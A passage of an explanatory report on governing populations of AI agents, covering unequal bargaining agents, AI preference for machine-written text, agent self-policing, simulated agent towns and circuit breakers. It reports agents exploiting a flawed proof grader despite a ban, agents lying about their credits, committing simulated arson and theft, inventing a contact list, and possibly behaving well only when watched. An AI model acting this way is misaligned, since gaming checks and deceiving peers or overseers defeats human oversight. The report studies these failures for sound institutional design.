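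Instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no detectable effect on what they earned or paid once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that another study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's prompts did affect results.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

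Baronchelli explains this by saying that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That will be true in most real markets, but it does not explain this survey, because Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs before asking them to rank the runs. A more likely explanation is that a few dollars mattered less to participants than whether they wanted the goods.

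The survey was also too small to show that people cannot tell the difference. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the survey would usually have missed even a real preference of 60 to 40.

The evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence that people failed to notice it, although the gap may partly reflect Opus finding better trading partners as well as bargaining better. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues in a friendly market, whereas firms that profit from every extra dollar would have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

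### A preference for machine-written text

A person can also lose out before bargaining starts, if the buyer's agent never picks their offer. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had one description by a human and others by language models. They showed a model one description of each kind, in both orders, and asked it which item to recommend. They also asked 13 people which they preferred, without saying who had written what.

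| Item | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item, but the gap for products is still too wide to dismiss easily. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where sellers would have to pay for a good model to write their advertisements or risk being passed over.

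The cause is less clear. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nothing in the descriptions identified the author, so the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship itself. The effect on a seller whose advertisement loses is the same either way, but the cause matters for the remedy, because hiding the author's identity would not help if models favor a certain style.

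*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general tastes predicted, which could be chance. The analysis would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. The five models mostly shared one taste, so a seller would not need a different text for each buyer's model.

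A hiring study described by the University of Maryland (2026) found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by other models, but this effect was smaller and less consistent than the preference for AI writing over human writing. The researchers had some success with two remedies: telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, and taking a majority vote among several models. But if the models all favor AI-written text, a vote could remove only the part of the bias that differs between them.

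Żatuchin also found that the order of the two texts often mattered more than their content. In a typical test, order alone decided the choice for 40% of items. A marketplace decides which offer an agent sees first, so this effect would give it great influence over sales. Random ordering would spread the advantage of a favored position evenly among sellers but would not make the agents choose better.

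All these results for products, papers and films come from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The bias in current models could be much larger or smaller.

### Can the market's designer correct for unequal agents?

Tomašev and colleagues accept that equal tokens do not make agents equal, because a more capable agent can bid more cleverly and get more out of what it buys. Project Deal supports this objection, but it tested free-form bargaining, where skill matters most. In the clinic's sealed auction, a winner pays the highest losing bid, so an assistant gains nothing by bluffing. It still has to judge how much its patient wants the appointment, and a better model may do this more accurately.

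*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two other remedies. One is to guarantee everyone a basic agent. This would help people who have none, but the basic agent would have to keep up with the best agents. Haiku was a competent agent, and its users still lost money to Opus. The other remedy is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That would stop strong agents from exploiting weak ones, but people with weak agents could no longer sell to people with strong ones, who may have the most money to spend.

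Advantages could also build up over time. A firm with a better agent earns more, attracts more customers and collects data that improve its agent further. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) weighs this against the possibility that cheap, widely available agents let small firms do work that once needed a large staff. An agent that compares offers across many sites could also weaken large platforms' hold over their users. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes taxing any group of agents that accumulates excessive computing power, which would require defining "excessive" and tracing who owns what.

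There is not yet enough evidence to say which tendency will be stronger, but test markets could supply some. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market in which agents hire one another, and measures how unequally wealth and completed contracts are distributed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates agents that buy from businesses and, based on its results, calls for markets that still work when agents choose badly.

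One objection to markets is that some things should not have a price at all, and better agents would not answer it. Most people accept selling a hotel room to whoever pays more, but not a kidney or a vote. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophers Debra Satz and Michael Walzer on this limit to markets. Walzer argues that goods belong to separate spheres, and that success in one should not give people an advantage in another.

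Tokens maintain such a boundary only if people cannot sell them. If poor patients could sell 100 medical tokens for €50, many would, and the rich would again get most of the appointments. But a ban on sales could hurt healthy patients who have no use for their tokens and would prefer the cash. It also needs policing, because an assistant could let someone else use its patient's tokens in return for a payment elsewhere.

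A lottery can include people without an agent more easily than an auction can. If a patient phones the clinic, the receptionist can enter them in the same draw as everyone else, with the same chance of a slot. In an auction, the receptionist would have to ask a worried patient to name a bid and explain what the other 999 patients' software was likely to offer.

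## Can agents police one another?

The clinic's lottery works only if somebody catches people who enter under false names or sell their slots. An operator watching thousands of agents will miss a lot, but the agents often see what the others are doing. Some researchers therefore want agents to do part of the policing, modeled on how people look after shared land and water.

### Ostrom's principles

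The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had kept a shared resource in good condition for generations without dividing it up or handing it to the state. They had clear rules about who belonged, and four of their other practices bear directly on agents:

- Monitoring by participants. The people who watch over the resource use it themselves or answer to those who do.
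- Graduated sanctions. A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
- A say in the rules. Most people who have to follow a rule can take part in changing it.
- Cheap dispute resolution. Members can settle a quarrel quickly and close to home.

Suppose farmers take turns opening a gate on a canal. The next farmer in line is already waiting at the gate, so they can see without extra effort when a neighbour closes it late. A small fine for the first late closing discourages a second one without ruining a farmer who made an honest mistake.

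Assistants at the clinic have less reason to monitor one another. If an assistant reports a rival for asking too often and the clinic excludes that rival, the first assistant's patient competes with 998 others instead of 999. The patient's chance of a slot rises from 10% to 10.01%, which hardly justifies the effort. In a market with only two hotels, each has a strong incentive to report the other, even falsely, because a suspension would leave it with all the guests.

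### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study in which some agents began policing others without being told to. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating.

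All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. tbreak reports that they had the same core instructions but different mathematical specialities. They had to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises to unsolved problems.

The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. When the grader accepted a proof, the platform added it to the library and closed the problem for good, so only the first agent to submit got credit. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

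In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader and got fake proofs accepted. Agents browsing the library for good techniques found the fakes and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted fake proofs for the other 34 problems.

Nine agents exploited the flaw despite the ban. Another five refused at first and then joined in. Twenty-four objected. The 62 who never noticed kept working on hard proofs until there were no problems left.

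The five converts had seen that the threat was empty. One wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because other agents had cheated and kept their credit. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, adds in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that some agents gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to cheats who had put in a fraction of the effort.

One objector, prover-beta, examined the library, told three others privately that they had been "swindled", and stopped proving until the organisers put things right. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers remove the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

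The same split between cheats, converts and objectors appeared in other runs, so it was not a fluke. But Prover-phi also guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems to see whether agents would cheat. If other objectors suspected this too, some may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching, and fewer than 24% might object during ordinary work.

### Why the objectors failed

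The swarm had one of Ostrom's four practices and lacked the rest.

| Practice | What the agents had |
|---|---|
| Monitoring by participants | A library and a board that every agent could read |
| Graduated sanctions | No means of penalising a cheat or removing a fake proof |
| A say in the rules | Freedom to propose fixes, but no procedure for adopting one |
| Cheap dispute resolution | A complaints line that nobody read until the run was over |

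Rewarding agents for being first made matters worse. An agent that audited the library earned nothing for it and lost time on its own proofs, while agents that cheated kept their credit permanently. Paglieri and colleagues, quoted by tbreak, call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

That diagnosis is plausible, but the run shows only that objectors without power fail. They might also have failed with some kinds of power. If removing a proof had required a majority of the 100 agents, the 24 objectors would have had less than half an hour to win 27 more votes from agents that had noticed nothing. If any three agents could have suspended a proof, the objectors could have acted at once, but the 14 cheats could also have suspended honest proofs.

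A safer rule would let any agent challenge a proof, regardless of how many others agreed. The challenge would suspend the credit until an independent reviewer had checked the proof, and an agent that made baseless challenges would lose credit itself. This is close to what the objectors wanted. They asked the organisers to disqualify cheats, reopen problems and repair the grader, which is more like appealing to an authority than governing themselves.

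According to The Next Web, the researchers reject the obvious alternative of building a better grader, because agents that cheat would be faster and more persistent than anyone patching it. This argument is not very strong for mathematics, since software can check formal proofs far more strictly than this grader did, and several of the agents suggested how. It is stronger for work that no program can fully grade, such as a market forecast or a medical summary, which somebody has to read and judge.

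### Open channels or closed ones

Paglieri and colleagues argue that agents should be allowed to communicate, even though the break-in at Hugging Face made a ban tempting. In passages that The Indian Express quotes, they warn that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and recommend "structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels". They note that the library that spread the cheat also allowed other agents to detect it. Clark adds that people can also read monitored channels and step in.

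Isolation failed at OpenAI, but only for a small minority of the agents. DeepMind did not run a version of its experiment without communication. Without the library, prover-theta could still have cheated, but every other agent would have had to discover the flaw for itself, which would probably have slowed the cheating a great deal. The Next Web says that cutting communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit, but the audit did not save any problems.

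The audit was useless during the run because nobody with any power was reading it. The case therefore supports channels that someone monitors and can act on within minutes, but gives little support to openness alone. Anderson points out, however, that a group may be impossible to monitor even if each of its members can be monitored. For example, one agent might ask for a file and another might send it, with neither message looking wrong by itself. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cautions that transparency can help agents hold one another to account but can also help them coordinate without permission.

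How much agents should communicate also depends on their work. Agents that build on one another's results need a common channel, but rival sellers' agents do not, and a private channel helped them fix prices in Anthropic's pricing game. Reviewers can agree too soon if they discuss their work early, so Törnberg suggests that they record their judgements before they see anyone else's.

A direct test would give the same 71 problems to swarms with no channel, swarms with a channel that nobody reads, and swarms with a channel that a person monitors and can act on. It would have to count hidden channels as well as fake proofs, because the argument for openness is that agents create hidden channels when the official one is closed.

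### Towns that pass their own laws

Unlike DeepMind's objectors, the agents in a simulation by the company Emergence AI had many formal powers. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that each started with ten agents and ran for up to 15 days. In four towns, every agent used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture of models.

Agents buy energy with credits and die if their energy runs out. At the town hall, any agent can propose a law, a penalty, a new tool or the removal of another agent. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents vote for it, and an administrator, itself a language model, carries it out. Agents can also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings. The makers' rules prohibit all three, but the software allows them.

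The crime figures below come from the company's own summary, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest from the paper.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Articles agents added to the constitution | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 12 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

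The Gemini town and the mixed town both kept passing laws while their agents committed hundreds of crimes, which were breaches of the makers' bans. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the laws they had passed themselves, so the results do not show agents voting for a law and then breaking it. They do show that a town can have an active legislature and a great deal of violence at the same time. The crime total for the mixed town is uncertain, because the paper's counts by agent add up to a different number, 237.

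The Claude town was the success on crime, but 98% of its agents' votes across 58 proposals were in favour, which Emergence AI describes as a rubber stamp. Its agents also told the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, an agent claimed to have no credits left and asked others for help while the town's ledger showed that it had some. A lie told to five agents counted five times, so there were fewer than 18 separate incidents.

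The voting rule may have made penalties hard to impose. With ten agents, the 70% threshold requires seven votes, so any four agents can protect one another. In a group of three, it requires all three votes, so an accused agent can block its own punishment. One agent, Mira, instead cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

In some cases, agents punished each other directly. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, which hit back at once. Threats and theft followed within 90 minutes, and by the end of the first day five agents had broken the rules. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent named Flora burned the library twice and the home of a Claude agent named Kade twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The agent with Kade's role in the all-Claude town committed no crimes.

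Akkil and colleagues treat Kade's behaviour as a sign that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours' norms. Kade's behaviour also looks like punishment by a victim that the town had failed to protect. Ostrom's graduated sanctions are a way to avoid such feuds, because the group sets the penalty and limits its size. Neighbours can also improve an agent's conduct. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, though only three of them lived there.

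Any system of policing has to decide which accusations to believe, and the simulation shows a risk in leaving this to a language model. The researchers had a model search every action for deception, then checked its findings against the records. In the Gemini and mixed towns, it flagged 44 actions, of which the researchers confirmed 17, rejected 10 and could not settle the other 17. Some of the rejected cases were truthful reports of theft or arson that the model had labelled as lies, so a court that relied on it would have punished witnesses.

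The crime rates are weak evidence of how these models behave at work. The paper reports one representative run for each town, with ten agents and the developers' cheaper models. The makers' instructions also listed punching among the ways to gain influence before adding that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool recommended it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

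### When agents review each other's work

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison of ways to organise agents. It turns seven historical governments into structures for small teams and tests each structure on the same tasks with the same model. It measures how well the teams did their tasks, not whether they followed rules, but some of the structures include agents that can reject another agent's work.

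The table gives the average score, in per cent, on 23 office tasks such as managing a calendar or drafting an email. It covers five of the seven structures and a single agent for comparison.

| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31 | 22 | 64 |
| Mongol Empire: a chain of specialists with no reviewer | 59 | 67 | 46 |
| Tang China: one reviewer that sends work back | 88 | 22 | 27 |
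| US federal: five reviewers that can end a task | 43 | 13 | 51 |
| Edo Japan: teams that work in parallel | 84 | 12 | 88 |
| Athens: seven agents that vote | 68 | 13 | 58 |

The Tang structure was the best for MiniMax, because the reviewer's objections led to better work, and the worst for Kimi. Kimi's reviewer rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved anything. The structure with five reviewers avoided such loops because a rejection ended the task, but its scores were poor or mediocre with every model.

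A reviewer that can reject work can therefore bring it to a halt unless there is a way to settle disagreements. The researchers' software can force an approval after a set number of rejections. That ends the deadlock, but where agents may cheat, it would reward an agent that keeps resubmitting fake work. An appeal to a second reviewer would avoid both problems but would require more computing.

The structures differed much less on a second set of 104 longer tasks, where the best beat the worst by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with 57 to 61 on the office tasks. Each combination of model, structure and task set ran only once, and a single office task is worth about four points, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance. Fei and colleagues conclude that no structure is best everywhere and that groups should be able to change their structure. Their results are also a reason not to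 copy a human constitution just because it has served people well.

### A journal for research agents

Törnberg, who co-wrote the data-leakage objection to the naming game, agrees that human institutions can only be a starting point. He combines Ostrom's work with research on how scientists find and correct errors to derive seven principles for institutions made up of agents. His example is a scientific journal in which agents write, review and edit.

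| Principle | Rule at a journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Reviewing earns credits, and submitting a paper costs credits | Careless reviews, or groups that approve one another's papers |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their posts by doing well, give reasons and face independent appeals | Established editors gather power, and others conform to please them |
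| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, and others judge how important it is | The parts may coordinate badly |
| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different model families | Agents that seem independent may share training data and errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | Publication is provisional, and the journal rewards agents that repeat or challenge studies | Pointless or strategic challenges |
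| People set the direction | People choose goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose methods | Agents pursue what is easy to measure and miss unexpected discoveries |
| The institution learns | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work separately may clash when combined |

Törnberg has built such a journal, MoltJournal, which implements the first five principles. Agents use it through a software interface. Its constitution is a machine-readable file, a public log records every decision, and each contribution carries the name of the model that produced it. Responsibility rests with the people or organisations that operate the agents.

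Törnberg designed and runs the journal, and the paper reports no results from it, so the principles remain proposals. The credit system shows why they need testing. Suppose each submission needs three reviews. An operator that submits 1,000 papers must then supply 3,000 reviews, which its agents could write in an afternoon without reading the papers closely. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but checking one in ten would require 300 more reviews, and somebody would have to judge the quality of those too.

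He proposes to test such rules on matched populations, meaning groups of agents with the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Researchers can rarely do this with people, because two countries or universities differ in many ways besides their rules.

DeepMind's swarm would suit this method. Researchers could vary whether a proof stays provisional for an hour and whether an agent earns credit for exposing a fake. Testing all four combinations would show whether the effect of each rule depends on the other. Rewarding audits might achieve a lot if a challenge can revoke a fake's credit, but nothing otherwise. Agents in a swarm influence one another, so a run with 100 agents counts as one observation. Twenty runs of each combination would take 8,000 agents, and the results might not carry over to another model.

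Törnberg wants these experiments to measure a population's capabilities separately from whether it respects its limits, because a rule that speeds up discovery might also encourage agents to pursue goals nobody gave them. He accepts that an experiment can test whether agents stick to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

### Members that can be copied

Unlike an agent, a farmer on Ostrom's canal is one person, expects to need water next year, and has some blind spots that the neighbours don't share.

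An operator can start as many agents as it can pay for. In a swarm of 100 agents that decided by majority vote, an operator with 51 of them would set the rules and clear its own agents when they cheated. Giving each operator one vote would prevent this as long as a company could not register as several operators. Self-government among agents therefore depends on someone outside the group verifying operators' identities.

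Copying also weakens graduated sanctions, because a copy of a suspended agent starts with a clean record. Under the constitution that Emergence World's agents started with, an agent remains responsible for its actions across versions, copies and changes of name. No town added an agent during the reported runs, so the runs did not test this rule.

Memory can be copied as well. Prover-theta saved its discovery for use in future runs, while prover-rho saved a warning about the flaw. If an operator copied prover-theta's memory into 1,000 new agents, all of them would be able to cheat from the start. If an operator restored a punished agent from a copy made before the offence, the agent would lose its memory of the offence and whatever it had learned from the punishment.

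Agents that share the same errors may all overlook the same offence. DeepMind's swarm is somewhat reassuring because its agents had identical models and still behaved in four different ways. But any of them could confirm the fraud by running a file. If the fake had been a persuasive but mistaken argument about a drug's side effects, all 100 agents might have accepted it, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that it was correct.

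Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by using papers with known errors, as Törnberg suggests. They could then count how often a second reviewer catches an error that the first one missed.

Mutual policing also requires a skill that agents still lack. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they have to deal with long-term peers that have their own goals, with no one in charge, as neighbours on a canal do.

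Giving agents a say in the rules raises a further difficulty because, unlike farmers, they mostly do not live with the rules they choose. If the booking assistants voted on how the clinic should share out appointments, the patients, including those without an assistant, would bear the consequences. Törnberg therefore reserves decisions about goals and acceptable risks for people who are accountable to those affected. Agents could still have a useful say in narrower matters, such as how long a reviewer may take before an appeal goes to someone else.

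## How can harm spread across thousands of agents be detected and stopped?

Policing usually starts with an act that someone can object to, such as submitting a fake proof, but some harms involve no such act. Suppose household assistants can switch their users' electricity supplier through a comparison site. One supplier cuts its price by 1%, and within an hour 60,000 assistants switch to it, each saving its household a few euros. The supplier has not bought enough power for that many new customers, so it buys more at emergency rates and raises its price. The assistants then move to the next cheapest supplier, where the same thing happens.

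*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle. The report, which Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, does not represent government policy.

An inspector who reviewed all 60,000 switches would find each one authorised, accurate and good for the household. The problem is their number and timing, which no one can see from a single record. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive.

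Reviewing every action would also be impractical. If 1,000 agents each act once a minute and a person needs a minute to check each action, the operator would need 1,000 reviewers.

### Measuring a population

Request volume is the easiest thing to measure. At the clinic, a counter on the booking system would show 1,000 requests a second when the system can handle only 50. But high volume can be harmless, or have a good cause such as a flu outbreak, so the operator also needs to know how quickly it is rising and how much capacity remains.

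Similarity measures how often agents make the same choice. If a share s₁ of the agents chooses the first option, s₂ the second and so on, the probability that two agents picked at random made the same choice is approximately

S = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If assistants split evenly among five electricity suppliers, S is 0.20. If 90% choose one supplier and the rest divide evenly among the other four, S is 0.81. The higher value might only mean that one supplier is much cheaper. A jump in S that prices do not explain, or one that happens within minutes, is a better warning sign.

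The same formula measures concentration among principals if each share is the fraction of agents that one principal runs. Suppose one company runs 400 of 1,000 booking assistants, and 600 patients run one each. If every agent is counted separately, each has a share of 0.1% and the index is 0.001. Grouping the agents by principal raises the index to about 0.16, roughly what it would be if six principals ran equal numbers of agents. The number of agents can also far exceed the number of known principals in practice. On Moltbook, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Measuring concentration therefore depends on reliable records of who runs each agent.

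In an interaction graph, each agent is a point, and a line joins any two agents that exchange messages, payments or files. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose searching this graph for groups that exchange a lot of information and stay together over time. They call such a group an "intelligence core" because it might function as a lasting unit with abilities that its members lack individually.

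To find such a group, an operator could map the links between agents each week, pick out groups with many internal links, and check which ones persist. This is harder than mapping human friendships because operators delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can act through others, so one stable group may look like a different set of agents each week. A group with many internal links may also be doing ordinary work, such as a company's accounting.

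The map is easier to interpret when the operator knows what it should look like. In July 2026, OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, so the map should have shown no lines between them, and a single message would have justified an investigation. But the map would have shown the agents' messages only if it included the software service where they left them. In a market, where agents are supposed to deal with one another, the operator needs a record of normal activity for comparison.

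### Finding abilities that no member has

Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers to watch for groups that regularly solve tasks none of their members can solve alone. Suppose four agents each attempt the same 100 tasks. The best agent solves 40, and 65 are solved by at least one agent. Together, the four solve those 65 and 15 more. The group solves 40 more tasks than its best member, but 25 of those could be solved by sending each task to the right agent. Only the other 15 show an ability that no member has alone.

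A fair test must also give agents working separately as much computing power as the group. Anthropic's forum of agents, for example, found far more security flaws than agents working separately, but it also used much more computing power.

No one could test every possible group of agents, because a population of 1,000 contains more than 41 billion groups of four. The interaction graph can narrow the search to groups that work together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups complete, and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. A sudden jump in a group's problem-solving would be more worrying if the group were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

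The paper acknowledges that collective ability may grow gradually, so a fixed threshold could miss it and overseers would have to watch the trend. These proposals have not been tested in experiments. The paper also does not specify how many kinds of task a group would have to master, or how large a jump should cause alarm. Measures of volume and similarity are closer to practical use because operators already have much of the data.

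### The Flash Crash

Financial markets had to deal with large numbers of fast trading programs long before language-model agents existed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. This "Flash Crash" temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion in market value, according to Reid and colleagues. Staff of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the results of their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

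*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes a market already nervous about economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, for the legitimate purpose of protecting its existing investments against a fall in share prices.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule uses heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and immediately resell them to one another, volume might rise to 200,000. The program would then sell 18,000, even though no new buyers wanted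 to keep them.

Chilton says the trouble spread to other markets within minutes as traders who profit from price differences moved between them. Many participants withdrew. With so few buyers left, some securities traded at absurd prices, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were also 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, for over five minutes from 2:44 p.m.

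At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. This gave buyers time to return, and the futures price began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling for several more minutes.

*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for standardised "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading. The market-wide limits in force in 2010 had not been triggered, and regulators later tightened them. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

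Exchanges also prevent any single share from trading outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The five-second pause worked under favourable conditions, because the exchange received every order for the contract, had one price to watch and could stop trading immediately. An agent population may have no equivalent of a price, and its activity may be spread over many platforms. Some shares kept falling despite the pause, which shows that harm can continue elsewhere when a pause covers only one of several linked systems.

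### Brakes for agents

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it could be triggered when transactions between agents rise rapidly, one group takes an unusual share of resources, or agents create new tools at an unusual rate. It would first raise charges or slow access for particular agents or one part of the market, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort.

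A rate limit applies all the time, not just in an emergency. If the clinic allows each assistant one request a minute, 1,000 assistants send about 17 a second, well within its capacity of 50. But 10,000 assistants following the same rule would send 167 a second, so the clinic has to lower the individual limit as the population grows. With 10,000 assistants, each could send only one request every 200 seconds.

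Staged release limits how many agents can cause harm before anyone notices a problem. Reid and colleagues recommend beginning in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more of both as confidence grows. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. For example, the clinic could handle 40 booking assistants that each ask once a second, but 100 would overload it. The operator should calculate the next stage's load in advance and run each stage long enough for conventions to form among the agents.

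Setting a circuit breaker's threshold involves a trade-off between stopping runaways early and avoiding unnecessary halts. Suppose the electricity comparison site normally handles 100 switches a minute. In a runaway, the rate doubles every minute, and each switch costs €10 to undo. The site has two runaways a year. It also has harmless busy periods, and each unnecessary halt costs €5,000 in staff time and lost savings for households. The breaker acts at the end of the minute in which the rate reaches the threshold.

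| Threshold (switches a minute) | False alarms a year | Switches before a runaway stops | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 600 | €212,000 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 3,000 | €80,000 |
| 6,400 | 0 | 12,600 | €252,000 |

The low threshold wastes money on false alarms, and the high one triggers a halt too late. Even at the best of the three settings, four of the year's six halts are unnecessary, so staff need a quick way to end them.

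Late data would make every setting worse. If the site's figures arrive two minutes late, as stock quotes arrived late in the Flash Crash, the yearly cost of the middle threshold rises from €80,000 to €272,000. The low threshold then becomes the cheapest, but it still costs €260,000, so faster measurement can save more than a better threshold.

Slowing activity before stopping it can also reduce the cost. Suppose the site caps switches at 400 a minute and makes the rest wait while staff investigate, so that a false alarm costs only €200. The total is then €60,000 a year if staff take five minutes to confirm a real runaway. If they take ten, it is €100,000, which is more than the automatic halt at 1,600 would cost.

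Thresholds also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests when it has a handful of competitors, then faces dozens six months later. As more households acquired assistants, the site would have to recalculate what counts as normal.

Reid and Tomašev, each writing with colleagues, both advise keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents can't adjust their behaviour to it. This conflicts with the case for public rules, since people can't easily challenge a limit they don't know. The site could publish what it measures and what a halt involves, and let an independent auditor check the exact trigger.

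### What changes with the number of owners

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents, although some owners may adopt voluntary standards.

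They then examine four governance practices that come under stress. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Authorisation means ensuring that agents act only with a principal's permission. Oversight means people can understand what agents are doing and intervene. Evaluation means determining whether the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose.

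| Practice | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The cause is split across several agents' records | Each organisation's records stop at its own boundary | Many agents have no identity that others can verify |
| Authorisation | Sub-agents keep running after their supervisor stops | An agent commits its owner to a deal the owner cannot reverse alone | Copies of an agent may keep running with nobody able to stop them all |
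| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review | Each owner sees only its own agents | Messages between agents may become unreadable to people |
| Evaluation | Agents that pass tests alone may fail together | No member can test the whole system alone | Tests go out of date as the population changes |

When one organisation owns all the agents, it can apply every control itself. One of the main controls is the structured handoff, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of sending free text. If a booking has no departure airport, for example, it stops instead of going ahead on a guess. The report also recommends records of every action in the chain, permission checks at every important step, and a maximum workload for human reviewers. The organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors. If they catch 30 of 50, they probably miss about 40% of similar errors in ordinary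 work.

Federated governance adds controls that members have to agree on. Members need a shared vocabulary, because two agents can read the same entry differently. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee and the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates. Members would also test their agents together, allow a cooling-off period before large deals become final, and share monitoring and circuit breakers. In open environments, an organisation can do little more than treat every unknown agent as untrusted and limit how much its own agents can do or spend.

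Using different models offers only partial protection. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up, the agent created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who created the file and from what source might have helped more than mixing models did.

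The report covers a selection of possible controls and does not measure how well they work together. Its industry interviews suggest that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions in mid-2026, so most have little experience with the problems it describes. But a population of agents can form without anyone planning it, as one did at OpenAI. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation chooses its tier, but they warn that a service built for people may end up dealing with customers' agents. The clinic could enter an open environment this way without deciding to.

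### Who could see the whole population?

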